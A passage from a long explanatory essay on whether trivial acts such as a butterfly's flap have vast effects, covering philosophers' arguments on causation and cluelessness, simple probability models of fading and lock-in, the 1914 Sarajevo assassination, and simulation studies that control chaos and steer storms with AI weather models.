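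Quillien proposes that people imagine many alternatives to what happened and judge a cause by how strongly it correlates with the effect across them. The study *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning* by Rehder, Zheng and colleagues tested models of this kind on 47 students. The students learned how four hormones in mice affected one another, then judged to what extent one hormone was present or absent because of another. The two best models' predictions correlated at about 0.95 with the students' average ratings on these judgments, but the average correlation with individual students' ratings was only 0.73. In one of these models, the typical student imagined alternatives by giving about a quarter of the weight to what had actually happened and the rest to what usually happens.

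The experiment did not involve chaos, but the model clearly implies that people should deny that the butterfly caused the tornado if they let the rest of the weather vary even slightly in the alternatives they imagine. The flap would then have almost no correlation with the tornado. But Park notes that physicists and philosophers who know the mathematics routinely describe the flap as a cause. They have learned to hold the rest of the weather exactly fixed, which people rarely do when they explain a fire. This contrast fits Park's view that there are two ideas, though it suggests that everyday usage leans towards predictability.

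### Almost everything causes almost everything

Schwitzgebel and the philosopher of physics Jacob Barandes do not treat the abundance of causes as a problem. In a chapter of *The Weirdness of the World* (2022 draft), they argue that almost everything you do causes almost every kind of future event. This is about the strongest case anyone has made for the vast influence of trivial acts, and it doesn't rely on chaos. It develops Schwitzgebel's earlier argument about raising a hand and relies on four assumptions:

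1. The universe is infinite.
2. It continues forever after *heat death*, the thin, nearly uniform state that remains when the stars have burned out.
3. Chance fluctuations after heat death occasionally produce whole galaxies like ours, and the rate at which they do so does not keep falling.
4. An ordinary act sends out endless chains of disturbed particles, which sometimes strike those galaxies.

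Given infinitely many opportunities, anything with a fixed chance above zero will almost certainly happen, however small the chance. At one toss per second, a run of 100 heads would take about 4 × 10²² years to turn up, which is still a finite time. So one day a particle from the chain that your hand began will save the scientist in Schwitzgebel's earlier argument. It will trigger an alert on a radio telescope, which will distract her from an email and so postpone the hike on which she would have fallen.

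Schwitzgebel and Barandes call all this speculative but present it as the most natural reading of standard physics. They say there is no evidence that space curves back on itself, and that leading cosmologists think the best theories of the early universe imply infinite space. The third assumption is less secure. It fails if the universe settles into a state with no fluctuations, as some interpretations of quantum mechanics allow, or if the fluctuations become rarer too quickly. If the chance of saving a scientist were 1 in 100 in the first age after heat death, 1 in 200 in the next, 1 in 400 in the one after, and so on, the chances would add up to only 1 in 50, even over infinite time. *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, which gives a similar account, allows that new episodes of cosmic inflation might produce the galaxies instead. The particles would then also need some way to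 affect those galaxies.

The causal chains might also end. A particle could be absorbed by something without changing what that thing does next, or it could have the same effect that another particle would have had anyway. Schwitzgebel and Barandes answer that each disturbance affects many more particles, so the number of branches grows, and they expect some to go on forever. A reader of Schwitzgebel's earlier post, *Almost Everything You Do Causes Almost Everything*, worried that the expansion of the universe would eventually leave every particle alone in its own region. Schwitzgebel replied that this ignores fluctuations, which would keep producing new things for a particle to interact with.

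The claim that the scientist would have died "but for" your hand faces a harder problem. It compares two futures and requires the same freak galaxy, with the same scientist in it, to appear in both. But Schwitzgebel and Barandes also assume that quantum chance is built into nature. Someone who agrees with Morgenbesser can hold the chance events fixed and keep the scientist in both futures, at least where the chain of effects from your hand has not disturbed the conditions that produced her. On Slote's view, if you had kept your hand down, nearly all the later fluctuations might have come out differently, including those that no particle from your hand could reach. And if Hájek is right, there is no truth about which galaxies would have appeared in that case.

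A reader of the earlier post suggested that quantum randomness might break the chain. Schwitzgebel replied that a system that absorbs a photon gains energy and so must behave differently afterwards. This makes it plausible that the photon has some effect, but it does not settle which chance events would have occurred without the photon.

Another reader objected that the photon's signal would soon be lost among all the others, so "causation" was no longer the right word. Schwitzgebel replied that this is a matter of terminology. He prefers to use the word liberally, but his concern is whether the scientist would have died without the photon.

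The chapter even claims that you can control people in the distant future. If you raise your hand intending that someone, some day, should raise theirs as a result, then infinitely many people eventually will. Schwitzgebel and Barandes call these people your puppets. But they identify the puppets by the result, much as an archer might draw a target around wherever the arrow landed. If you raised your hand slightly differently, the particles would go elsewhere and you would have different puppets. If you then raised your other hand, the first set might not respond at all. (They can get more dependable puppets only by supposing that space is finite and loops back on itself, so that every chain keeps crossing every other.)

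They recommend intending good things anyway, but admit that almost every kind of event will happen whatever you intend. On their assumptions, the probability that a stray particle will some day save a scientist from a fatal fall is practically 1 whether or not you raise your hand.

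## Do the effects of everyday acts on human history fade as well?

Nobody has equations for human history, so nobody can prove that it mixes or run it a hundred times from slightly different starting states. The main argument that trivial acts change its course comes from biology. Each person exists only because one particular sperm met one particular egg, and almost anything can change which ones meet.

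### Richard and Angie

In a 2000 paper, the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit called Richard in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC. Richard has killed everyone in a village except Angie, a pregnant woman he spares on a whim. In the story, Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. If Richard had killed her, Hitler would never have been born, so Lenman counts Hitler's millions of victims as Richard's too.

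Angie would not have been unusual, because most people of her time who had any descendants in the 20th century had Hitler as one. Shiller points out that Hitler's family tree has about 2¹⁰⁰ places, or 10³⁰, in her generation, and only a few hundred million people were alive to fill them.

Shiller counts a child as a different person if it has different parents or different DNA. Murdering a future parent changes who is born, and so does setting two friends up on a blind date or delaying a couple by a minute. When one person changes, all of that person's children change too, and on average the number of changed people at least doubles with each generation. Thirty doublings produce more than a billion people, more than were alive at any time in the Middle Ages. The changed people also affect their neighbours, for example by quarrelling with them or keeping them up late, which changes who is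 born in unrelated families.

Hájek contrasts this with a stone thrown into a pond, whose ripples soon die away. If you had gone to the pub instead of helping the old lady across the street, he says, the children born later might have included new Buddhas and Einsteins. Had you arrived a millisecond later, they might have been new Hitlers and Stalins. (He asks readers to take the example with a generous pinch of salt.)

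Lenman concluded that if an act's rightness depends on its consequences, we are clueless about which acts are right. But the philosopher Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that unpredictable effects of this sort don't prevent us from deciding what to do.

His argument also needs to show that different people would lead to a different history. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009), a handout for an ethics course, lists the obvious reply that Hitler's birth may not have been necessary for the Holocaust. Some things do seem to happen no matter who is alive. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each worked out natural selection, so the world would probably have had the theory without either of them, but only Tolstoy would have written *War and Peace*. Shiller doesn't rely on this reply. He finds Lenman's case powerful and thinks its weakness is that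 it leaves out chance.

### Moore's trifling modifications

The philosopher G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that the effects of most acts fade. In his view, an act first makes a prominent change in a small area. Over time, events depend more and more on circumstances that would have been the same whatever the person had done, until the act's effects are only "trifling modifications spread over a very wide area". Most very good or very bad things are prominent, local changes, so an act's distant effects would seldom outweigh its immediate ones. Moore was hesitant about this and offered no proof.

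But an event can depend on many things and still be sensitive to each of them, just as changing any number in a long list by one changes whether the total is odd or even. Similarly, many circumstances bring a particular sperm to a particular egg, and a small change in almost any of them produces a different child. Shiller notes that Moore wrote when little was known about genetics and may not have grasped this.

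Moore's suggestion therefore looks wrong about what happens, but Shiller argues that it is right about the odds if the laws of nature leave many events to chance. Lenman had set aside the possibility of such chance events because he thought endlessly branching futures would only make things worse for his opponents.

The probability of Hitler's birth is zero if Richard kills Angie. It is still tiny if he spares her, because a long series of accidents has to go the right way. According to Shiller, any two parents can produce about 70 trillion combinations of chromosomes. Even if Hitler's parents had been certain to meet and marry, the chance that one of their children would have had his combination was well under one in a trillion. So sparing Angie was necessary for Hitler's existence but raised its probability by less than 10⁻¹².

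But Lenman's story is forceful because of what Hitler did, and somebody else might have done something similar. Shiller sees no reason to think that a 20th-century dictator *like* Hitler would have been much less likely if Angie had died.

### A sample of futures

Before Richard decides, many futures are open. Sparing Angie closes some of them and killing her closes others. Shiller treats the futures that remain as a sample of those that were open before, and argues from three premises:

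1. Large random samples closely resemble the population they come from.
2. The futures that a routine act leaves open are distributed as if someone had drawn them at random from all the futures open before.
3. If chance events are everywhere, any act leaves open a very large number of futures.

If all this is true, the futures in which Angie lives and those in which she dies both resemble the full set. They therefore resemble each other, and the total variation distance between them is small. This applies only to outcomes described by their moral, social, cultural or political features. A genocide counts as a difference between two histories, but the position of the sand on a beach, the usual gauge of railway tracks and the slogan of the leading soft-drink company do not.

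The first premise is ordinary statistics. The second includes "as if" because nobody draws the futures. The act, the laws of nature and the state of the world determine which ones remain. But a fixed rule can still produce a fair sample. Shiller says we could study Americans' political views by questioning the first thousand people whose social security numbers appear in the digits of pi. That choice isn't random, but pi has no connection with politics, so there is no reason to expect the sample to lean left or right.

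Unlike pi, Richard's choice affects what follows. Shiller replies that it affects the distant future only through coincidences, and compares it to one die among several in a shaken cup. How that die starts out can alter how all of them land, but only through a complicated series of collisions that favours no number. For the line to Hitler to continue, Angie has to meet a certain man at a certain time, which depends on what everyone else in the district is doing. Each later link can also affect history as much as Richard's choice did, and is just as likely to undo whatever bias his choice introduced.

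After a few centuries, the possible histories have little in common. Shiller imagines some in which the Sasanian empire of Persia extends across Africa and Manichaeism overtakes Christianity in Europe, and others in which an early industrial revolution in the East lines the African coast with rich trading cities. For Richard's mercy to make a genocidal dictator significantly more likely in the 20th century, its possible effects would have to favor that outcome on average in 735, 951, 1429 and at every date in between.

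### More futures than kinds of future

Shiller's third premise holds only if there are more futures than categories we sort them into. For comparison, a sample of five hundred people is a poor guide to a population divided into billions of groups.

To estimate the number of categories, he imagines rating every second of an eighty-year life on a scale from −2,000 to 2,000, which gives about 10¹³ possible totals per life. If the future contains a quintillion lives (10¹⁸), their combined value can take about 10³¹ levels. A shuffled deck of cards can be in more than 10⁶⁷ orders. If each order leads to a different future and we divide these futures evenly among the levels of value, one shuffle yields about 10³⁶ futures for every level.

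Total value is a crude description because it ignores when and where things happen. Shiller tries a much finer one, in which a million societies can each take any of 10¹⁰ forms and can change form every year for 10,000 years. This allows 10 to the power of 100 billion possible histories. But if each of seven billion people shuffled one deck, the decks could come out in 10 to the power of 469 billion ways. Even without shuffling, one fifty-fifty chance event per person per month would take only about four years to produce more possible futures than there are histories in this description.

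If the futures left open by an act were independent draws from the full set, the act would typically barely change the odds of each level of value. With 10⁶⁷ draws and 10³¹ levels of value, the typical total variation distance between the sample and the full set would be less than 10⁻¹⁸.

### A huge sample can still lean

Shiller's second premise includes an independence condition. Once we know the make-up of the full set of futures, learning how some of the futures an act leaves open turn out must give us no information about the others. The condition is there for the same reason that a pollster learns less about a country by questioning a million people from one town than by questioning a thousand people from all over it.

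A small failure of this condition matters more than any number of card orders. Suppose half of all the futures open before an act contain a genocide, the act leaves open *n* of them, and the correlation between any two of these is ρ. The share that contain a genocide will then typically differ from one half by

√(0.25 × (1/n + ρ × (1 − 1/n))).

| Number of futures | No correlation | Correlation of one in a million | Correlation of 0.01 |
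|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 | 0.05 |
| 10³⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.0005 | 0.05 |

If the correlation between futures is 0.01, the act typically changes the odds of genocide by about five percentage points, whether it leaves open a million futures or 10³⁶, because the correlated futures carry no more information than a hundred independent ones.

Futures become correlated when they share a lasting effect of an act. Suppose a captain puts a sailor with smallpox ashore on an island where nobody has been exposed to the disease. However many decks the islanders shuffle afterwards, nearly all their futures contain an epidemic. Counting the orders of the cards cannot distinguish Richard's mercy from the captain's decision. Shiller has to rely instead on his account of coincidences and diverging histories, and on the fact that nobody can name a lasting trend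 that sparing one villager would start.

That is a decent reason, and a very good one for a choice of breakfast cereal. But it comes close to assuming what Shiller set out to prove, because if an act leaves its futures independent, its effects on the odds have more or less faded already. He also makes exceptions. Angie's descendants should behave like anyone else's unless she was "genetically anomalous", and some special acts surely do shift the odds. Even a few routine acts should shift them by luck, just as a well-run poll occasionally gets an unrepresentative sample, though he expects this to be extremely rare with so many futures.

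### Two coins and a hundred tosses

Shiller illustrates the fading with two biased coins. One lands heads 98% of the time and the other lands tails 98% of the time. Someone picks a coin and tosses it, switching to the other coin whenever a toss goes against the bias, for a hundred tosses in all.

Under this rule, the next coin always favours the side that has just come up, so every toss has a 98% chance of repeating the one before. The starting coin's advantage shrinks by a factor of 0.98 − 0.02, or 0.96, each time. The chance that the hundredth toss matches the first coin's bias is therefore

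½ × (1 + 0.96¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.508.

This agrees with Shiller's "a little under 51%". He also writes in his preprint that the choice of starting coin shifts the odds of the final toss by less than 0.01, but by his own formula the shift is about 0.017, since the chance of heads is 0.508 if we start with the heads coin and 0.492 if we start with the tails coin. He may have measured the distance from an even chance, which is 0.008, rather than between the two starts. The error doesn't affect his argument, because another thirteen tosses would bring the shift below 0.01.

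How quickly the effect fades depends entirely on how often the process reverses itself. With a 2% chance of reversal per toss, the shift halves about every 17 tosses. If each coin went against its bias only once in a thousand tosses, a shift of 0.82 would remain after a hundred. Nobody has measured the corresponding rate for empires or religions. If each step in history were a 25-year generation with a 2% chance of reversal, an effect would take more than four centuries to lose half its strength, which is much slower than Shiller's word "quickly" suggests.

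### When the present state locks in

In Shiller's example, a reversal is always possible. He argues, correctly, that any bias with a continuing chance of reversal will probably be reversed eventually. But some changes end that chance. Once the last speaker of an unwritten language has died, no later accident brings the language back.

Suppose history can be in one of two states, such as a world with one dominant religion or another. At each step there is a 2% chance that it switches to the other state and a 2% chance that the current state locks in for good. Locking and switching are equally likely, so the starting state has a 1/2 chance of locking in before any switch. It can also lock in after two switches, with probability 1/8, after four, with probability 1/32, and so on, for a total probability of 2/3. If history starts in the other state, the probability that it locks into this same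 state is 1/3. The choice of starting state therefore permanently shifts the probability of each final outcome by 1/3.

| Steps | Shift with switching only | Shift with switching and lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.017 | 0.335 |
| 200 | 0.0003 | 0.333 |

The two processes look much the same for the first ten steps. After a hundred steps, the shift is twenty times larger in the process with lock-in.

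The permanent shift equals the chance of locking divided by the sum of that chance and twice the chance of switching. If the chance of switching stays at 2% per step, the shift is about 0.02 when the chance of locking is one in a thousand per step, and 0.71 when it is one in ten. An early choice therefore keeps more of its influence the sooner things settle, because they have less time to reverse.

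Lock-in preserves the influence an act already has on the odds. Someone who chooses the starting state permanently shifts the odds by 1/3, but a shopper whose choice of cereal changes the odds of the starting state by 10⁻²⁰ permanently shifts them by only a third of 10⁻²⁰. For the shopper to matter more, the purchase would have to gain influence over the odds later, and something would have to lock in the result before that influence faded.

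The doubling map shows that this is possible. The choice between two starting intervals a billionth wide affected the odds of the upper half only at step 29, when it completely determined whether the number was there. If each step also had a 2% chance of freezing the number, it would freeze at step 29 about 1% of the time, so the choice would permanently change the odds of the upper half by about 0.01. But this requires the act to fix the starting number to about nine decimal places. In history, chance events elsewhere would usually weaken such a concentrated effect before it occurred.

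### Sarajevo, 1914

On 28 June 1914, Gavrilo Princip, a young Bosnian Serb, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. A month later Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, and about a week after that most of Europe's great powers were fighting.

Unlike the flap of a butterfly's wings, the shooting of Archduke Franz Ferdinand foreseeably changed the odds of later events. Someone who knew about Europe's alliances and learned a day in advance that the shooting would happen should have thought it more likely that New Zealand, a part of the British Empire, would be at war in 1917.

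Scholars disagree about how much the shooting raised the odds of a great war. Some think Europe was already so close to war that another incident would have started it. Bismarck, who died in 1898, is said to have predicted that the next great European war would come from "some damned foolish thing in the Balkans", without naming a particular event. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argues that the war was avoidable. Franz Ferdinand's death gave Vienna a reason for war, and it also removed a powerful man who had opposed attacking Serbia. Lebow thinks that if Franz Ferdinand had lived, Europe might have got through the next few years and the danger might have passed.

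Each side is in effect guessing at two rates. Suppose that each year without the shooting would have brought some chance that another crisis started a great war and some chance that the tension ended peacefully. The probability of eventual war is the first chance divided by the sum of the two. If the chances were 20% and 2%, war would have come anyway with probability 0.91, and even a shooting that made war certain raised the probability by only 0.09. If they were 5% and 20%, the probability without the shooting was 0.2, and such a shooting raised it by 0.8. These figures are invented, and historians cannot estimate the real ones by counting because 1914 happened only once.

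The answer also depends on which event we ask about. Even if a great war was nearly inevitable, its start in August 1914 was not. Had the war begun in 1918, different young men would have been conscripted, and Russia, which was rearming fast, would have entered with a stronger army. So someone who thinks another trigger would have led to a great war anyway can still believe that the actual trigger greatly changed the odds of a Russian defeat.

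Princip nearly missed his chance. That morning a fellow conspirator had thrown a bomb at the archduke's car and failed to kill him. Later the archduke's driver took a wrong turning and stopped near Princip, without knowing he was there. For anyone who knew where Princip stood, that turning greatly raised the odds of an assassination.

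## Do better knowledge and finer control bring the vast influence back?

A passer-by in Sarajevo who had never heard of Princip would have thought nothing of the driver's wrong turn, but it would have looked deadly to anyone who knew where Princip stood. If knowing a little more can turn a trivial act into a momentous one, what would happen to the odds if somebody knew everything? This question leads to the most serious objection to measuring impact by probabilities.

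### An observer who knows everything

Suppose the world is deterministic, and an observer knows the exact state of every particle and can calculate what follows. For her, a tornado next month has a probability of either 0 or 1. If the butterfly's exact flap leads to the tornado, and one exact way of keeping still does not, the flap raises the tornado's probability from 0 to 1, which is the largest change possible.

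Distributional impact and trajectory divergence are then equal. When each act leads to a single certain outcome, the total variation distance is 1 if the outcomes differ and 0 if they are the same. Only one coupling is possible, so the probability that the outcomes differ is also 1 or 0. The butterfly therefore has a vast influence by both measures.

A commenter on *Does butterfly affect?* makes a milder version of this point. Today's weather models leave out so many small effects that one more wingbeat makes no difference to a forecast. But if a far more advanced predictor tracked every other wingbeat on Earth, adding this one might meaningfully change the predicted chance of a tornado. On this view, the flap seems not to change the odds mainly because we know too little.

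As knowledge improves, the influence returns faster in some systems than in others. In the earlier example of adding up 1,000 numbers, someone who knows the other 999 can say exactly what changing the 417th will do. But someone who knows only 998 of them still has to give the total a 50% chance of being odd, the same as someone who knows none.

Distributional impact depends, by definition, on a stated body of information. But if we want to say that the butterfly *really* has little influence, we need some reason to prefer odds that leave the tornado uncertain.

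### A penny and a nickel

An exact description also has to apply to both of the acts we compare. Park imagines that you choose a penny over a nickel, toss it, and get heads. Given exactly how the penny left your hand, heads was certain. Given only that you tossed the nickel, heads would have had a probability of 1/2. So choosing the penny seems to have raised the chance of heads by 1/2.

This can't be right, since both coins are fair. If you had picked the nickel and tossed heads, you could have used the same reasoning to credit the nickel. As with the motorcycle and the bus, comparing an exact act with a loosely described alternative makes every act seem to have raised the chance of whatever happened next. The apparent boost is always 1 minus the outcome's ordinary probability, so it is largest for the most surprising outcomes, such as 0.9999 for a tornado with a 1 in 10,000 chance.

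We can make the comparison consistently in two ways. If we describe both tosses loosely, the chance of heads is 1/2 with either coin, and the distance is 0. If we describe both exactly, we must choose one particular toss of the nickel, and the distance is 0 if it lands heads and 1 if it lands tails. The average distance over the many ways of tossing a nickel is 1/2, which is the probability that the results would differ.

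The all-knowing observer can compare the actual flap with any exact way of keeping still, but a few of those ways also lead to the tornado, and her knowledge of the actual world doesn't determine which one she should use for the comparison.

### Chances in the world

The objection assumes determinism. If nature leaves some events to chance, even complete knowledge of the present gives only odds.

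"Probability" can mean several things. A *chance* is an objective feature of the world, a *credence* is a person's degree of belief, and an *evidential probability* is the degree to which some evidence supports a claim. Hájek connects them using David Lewis's Principal Principle. According to its simplest form, a rational person who knows that an event's chance is 30% believes to degree 30% that it will happen. A chance doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, which can be foolish, so someone who defends measuring impact by changes in the odds would like the tornado to have an objective chance.

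Some physical laws seem to supply chances directly. Hájek mentions radioactive decay and Born's rule, which gives the odds of each result of a quantum measurement. In air, quantum uncertainty would grow quickly. If a molecule's direction is uncertain by about 10⁻⁷ radians, and each collision multiplies that uncertainty by a thousand, as in Palmer's estimate, three more collisions are enough to make its direction completely unpredictable, in well under a microsecond.

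But whether these are really chances is an open question. As Park notes, the answer depends largely on how physicists and philosophers resolve the measurement problem, the puzzle of what happens when someone measures a quantum system. In Bohmian mechanics, one of the proposed solutions, particles have exact positions and follow deterministic laws. If this is right, an all-knowing observer could predict every outcome after all.

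Some philosophers think there are chances even in a deterministic world. Hájek favours accounts, like Loewer's, that attach a chance to practically any event we might care about. He also lists an older approach, the *method of arbitrary functions*, which Park relies on for the butterfly.

### Red and black

A wheel divided into equal red and black sectors illustrates the method. The force of the spin determines the colour on which the wheel stops. As the force gradually increases, the result alternates between red and black, so the possible forces form a long series of narrow bands, each producing one colour. A croupier's spins vary in force, clustering around a typical value and becoming less frequent further from it.

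Each red band has a black neighbour that is almost as probable, because the croupier is hardly more likely to use one force than another a hair's breadth away. So red and black come out nearly even. If the bands are equally wide and the forces have a single peak, then

|P(red) − P(black)| ≤ the probability of the most likely band.

The bands become less probable on each side of the most likely, central band. When we alternately subtract and add their probabilities, moving outwards, the net amount subtracted on each side is between zero and the probability of the first band on that side. Each side can therefore cancel at most the probability of the central band, so the overall total lies between plus and minus that probability.

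If no band has a probability above 2%, the chance of red is between 49% and 51%. This is true of both a heavy-handed croupier and a gentle one, so replacing one with the other changes the chance of red by at most two percentage points, though it may still change the colour on about half of the spins.

The argument has this name because almost any function can describe how the croupier's force varies. Poincaré made it famous, and Park refers readers to modern treatments by Wayne Myrvold and Michael Strevens. In a chaotic system, the bands narrow exponentially the further ahead the outcome lies. Each time small differences double, the bands halve in width, and so does the possible gap between the two chances.

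So the near-even odds come from the way the wheel works. Two people can disagree about the croupier's habits and still have to agree that the odds of red are nearly even, provided each thinks the force could fall in any of many bands. This seems a good answer to the objection that the odds merely reflect someone's ignorance.

This answer is incomplete, because the method works only if the observer starts with some uncertainty. For the all-knowing observer, or a gambler whose camera can measure the force to within a single band, one band has a probability of 100% and the limit on the gap becomes useless. The odds are the same only for observers whose uncertainty covers many bands.

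Predicting events that depend on individual molecules would require an absurd amount of precision. If each collision multiplies errors by a thousand, each one uses up three decimal digits of the initial precision. Following a molecule through a thousand collisions, which takes a microsecond at most, would therefore require about 3,000 digits. Predicting a storm requires far less precision, but the calculation shows why slightly better instruments would not bring anyone close to the all-knowing observer.

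### Good milliseconds and bad ones

Hájek replies differently, granting the observer her knowledge but questioning whether a person could use it. Suppose God tells you that entering the pub 17 milliseconds after a given second would lead to a wonderful future, and that entering at 18 milliseconds would lead to a terrible one. You couldn't act on this, because nobody can time a step through a door to the millisecond. Hájek calls this problem *clumsiness*, and thinks it is worse than not knowing the consequences. Once inside, you would face the same problem with every movement of your hands.

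He concludes that exact versions of an act are not really options. You can decide to enter the pub within a particular second, but not within a particular tenth of a second, and even a tenth of a second contains a huge variety of possible futures. We can get around our clumsiness by describing the act more loosely, but then the description no longer picks out a single future.

The method of arbitrary functions can measure how much imprecise timing limits your control. Suppose good and bad milliseconds alternate, and your arrival times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of a tenth of a second around the moment you aim for. The most likely single millisecond then has a probability of about 0.4%. However carefully you aim, your chance of arriving in a good millisecond stays between 49.8% and 50.2%, so even if God told you which milliseconds were good, the tip would add at most 0.2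 percentage points to an even chance.

A clumsy person can still change the odds of many things. Hájek's example is a Galton board, an upright board on which balls bounce down through rows of pegs into a line of bins. Nobody can say where one ball will end up, but many balls together form a bell-shaped heap beneath the point of release. Anyone who moves that point to the left can be almost certain that the heap will move left as well. (He uses such cases to argue that ethics should judge acts by chances.)

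But that clumsiness is a limit of human hands, and someone with a mechanical door accurate to a tenth of a millisecond could make good use of God's tip. Park argues that control alone isn't enough either, because even someone with "god-like abilities of control" over the weather would need equally god-like powers of prediction to know which exact state to choose.

Nobody has either power over the real weather. In simpler systems, though, researchers have shown that far less than god-like powers will do.

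### Holding chaos in place

In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a way to control chaos with small adjustments. A chaotic system passes close to many repeating cycles but cannot stay on any of them, because the slightest error grows. In their method, the controller waits until the system comes near a chosen cycle, then keeps it there by repeatedly making slight changes to one of the system's settings.

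The doubling map has a cycle of this kind. One third doubles to two thirds, which doubles to one and a third, and dropping the whole part gives one third again. A number that starts at 0.334 follows this cycle for a few steps and then leaves it. If a controller waits until the number comes within 0.001 of either point, which usually takes a few hundred steps, she can put it on the cycle with a nudge of about 0.001. If she can measure the number to within 0.00001, it will be at most 0.00002 off the cycle at the next step, and nudges of no more than 0.00003 will keep it there indefinitely.

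She only needs to look often enough to catch each error while it is small, so she doesn't have to know the number exactly or predict it far ahead.

Miyoshi and Sun (2022) set a harder task in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*. Lorenz's three-variable model of convection traces a shape like a butterfly's two wings, circling in one wing and switching to the other at irregular intervals. Miyoshi and Sun aimed to keep the model in one wing. One run of the model stood in for nature, and the control program received only measurements of that run's three variables, taken every eight time steps with random errors of typically 1.4 units.

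After each set of measurements, the program made three forecasts from slightly different estimates of the current state. If any forecast switched wings, the program used the difference between one that switched and one that did not to choose the direction of a small push. It repeated the push at each of the next seven steps, then took new measurements. Miyoshi and Sun tried each size of push in 40 runs of 8,000 steps, and counted a run as a success only if the model never switched wings.

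| Size of each push | Push as a share of typical measurement error | Successful runs out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.4% | 2 |
| 0.03 | 2.1% | 39 |
| 0.05 | 3.5% | 39 |
| 0.1 | 7% | 33 |
| 0.3 | 21% | 29 |
| 0.5 | 35% | 21 |

These runs used forecasts about four circuits of a wing long. With forecasts shorter than about two and a half circuits, the success rate was very low whatever the size of the push. The model takes about 2.3 circuits on average to switch wings, so shorter forecasts often give too little warning. Bigger pushes did worse partly because the program sometimes pushed when the model would have stayed on the same wing, and an unnecessary push could do harm if it was large, though not if it was small. Pushes in random directions were ineffective.

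Pushes of 0.05 had a large effect even though the program's estimate of the state was typically wrong by 0.32. The data-processing inequality limits how much a single push can achieve. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.32, moving the curve by 0.05 gives a total variation distance of about 0.06. Given what the program knows, one push therefore cannot change the probability of any later event by more than about six percentage points, however much chaos amplifies it. The limit is 0.4 points for a push a hundredth the size of the uncertainty and 95 points for a push four times its size.

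The program got past this limit by repeatedly measuring and pushing, up to a thousand times in a run, which is not possible with a single flap.

*Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) kept the same Lorenz model in one wing and found that controllers that plan further ahead need smaller pushes, because each push has longer to grow. *Partial control of chaos* (2018) added random disturbances of up to 0.080 to a version of Lorenz's model. Corrections of no more than 0.055, smaller than the largest disturbances, were enough to keep it out of an unwanted state. Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, used small pushes to prevent extreme events in a larger model that they could observe only partly and imperfectly.

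### Steering a storm

A hurricane can vary in far more ways than a model with three variables, and meteorologists have much less control over it. From 1962 to 1981, the American Project Stormfury tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding their clouds from aircraft, without reliable success.

Until recently, most simulated attempts to weaken or redirect storms had a flaw that matters for the all-knowing observer. Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, call these "perfect model" experiments. Researchers simulate a storm, treat that run as the truth, and compare it with a second run that includes an intervention, even when the storm lasts longer than anyone could forecast it. This measures trajectory divergence. A tiny nudge that spares a city in that one run might have sent a slightly different storm into it.

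Sawada and colleagues instead gave their control program only imperfect hourly measurements of a simulated cyclone and a hundred forecasts that each reached one hour ahead. Every hour for three days, the program chose where to remove water vapour from the air just above the sea. The cyclone weakened in five of the six settings they tried. The program failed in the sixth, which let it act in the fewest places. The successful settings that intervened least might require treating less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time, compared with about 100,000 in an earlier study of cooling the ocean.

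The interventions were still enormous compared with the flap of a butterfly's wings. Each removed about half a gram of water vapour per kilogram of air, equivalent to cutting evaporation from the sea by a quarter to a half. Sawada and colleagues simulated only one cyclone, under six settings, which is not enough to give a success rate. They leave that to future work.

Changing a storm's path might take less effort than weakening it. In *Steering Tropical Cyclones Using Small Perturbations in an AI Weather Model*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to steer a simulation of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the United States in 2012. Six days before landfall, they disturbed the surrounding air at places where nearby air currents were about to separate most strongly. This moved the storm's track by 323 kilometres, compared with an average of 98 kilometres for disturbances with the same total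 energy in random places.

For the first five days, the targeted disturbances shifted the storm by only 36 to 50 kilometres. The shift grew when Sandy turned towards the middle latitudes. Disturbing the air over the North Pacific one day before that turn moved the track by 617 kilometres, so good timing nearly doubled the effect. But even these disturbances were larger than current engineering could produce.

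Even the random disturbances moved the storm by nearly 100 kilometres, so a large displacement alone does not show control. A better test would apply the same targeted disturbances to many slightly different versions of Sandy and check whether most of the storms moved in the intended direction.

*Weather Jiu-Jitsu* (Huang, Liu and Lall, 2026) reports similar tests, presented as proofs of concept, in the AI weather model Aurora. Small disturbances moved a simulated hurricane away from a major city and weakened a simulated severe freeze. How to apply such nudges to the real atmosphere, and how to monitor and correct the results, are still open questions. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) states that it is not computationally practical to calculate the best time, place and size for a nudge in a full model of the atmosphere.

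AI models make the search for a good nudge much faster, but the nudges they find may exploit faults in the model. Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, looked for changes in wind and temperature that would reduce rain about half a day later, in 219 extreme events from around the world. An existing method for fooling forecasting models almost eliminated rain in the target area, in some cases without increasing it nearby, which is physically unrealistic. Their own method reduced the rain less and moved some of it to neighbouring regions, which is more believable.

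These models also tend to lack much of the butterfly effect. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) ran four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which differ in the length of their time steps. In the version with 24-hour steps, tiny disturbances grew slowly, and forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. In the version with one-hour steps, they grew quickly, more as they do in physics-based models, but forecasts were useful for only two days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues blame training data that leave out fast, small-scale motions.

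This probably makes steering look easier than it is, because small unplanned disturbances hardly grow in such a model and so interfere little with a planned nudge. The problem may be less serious for nudges as large as those in the Sandy experiment, because AI and physics-based models respond similarly to large disturbances.

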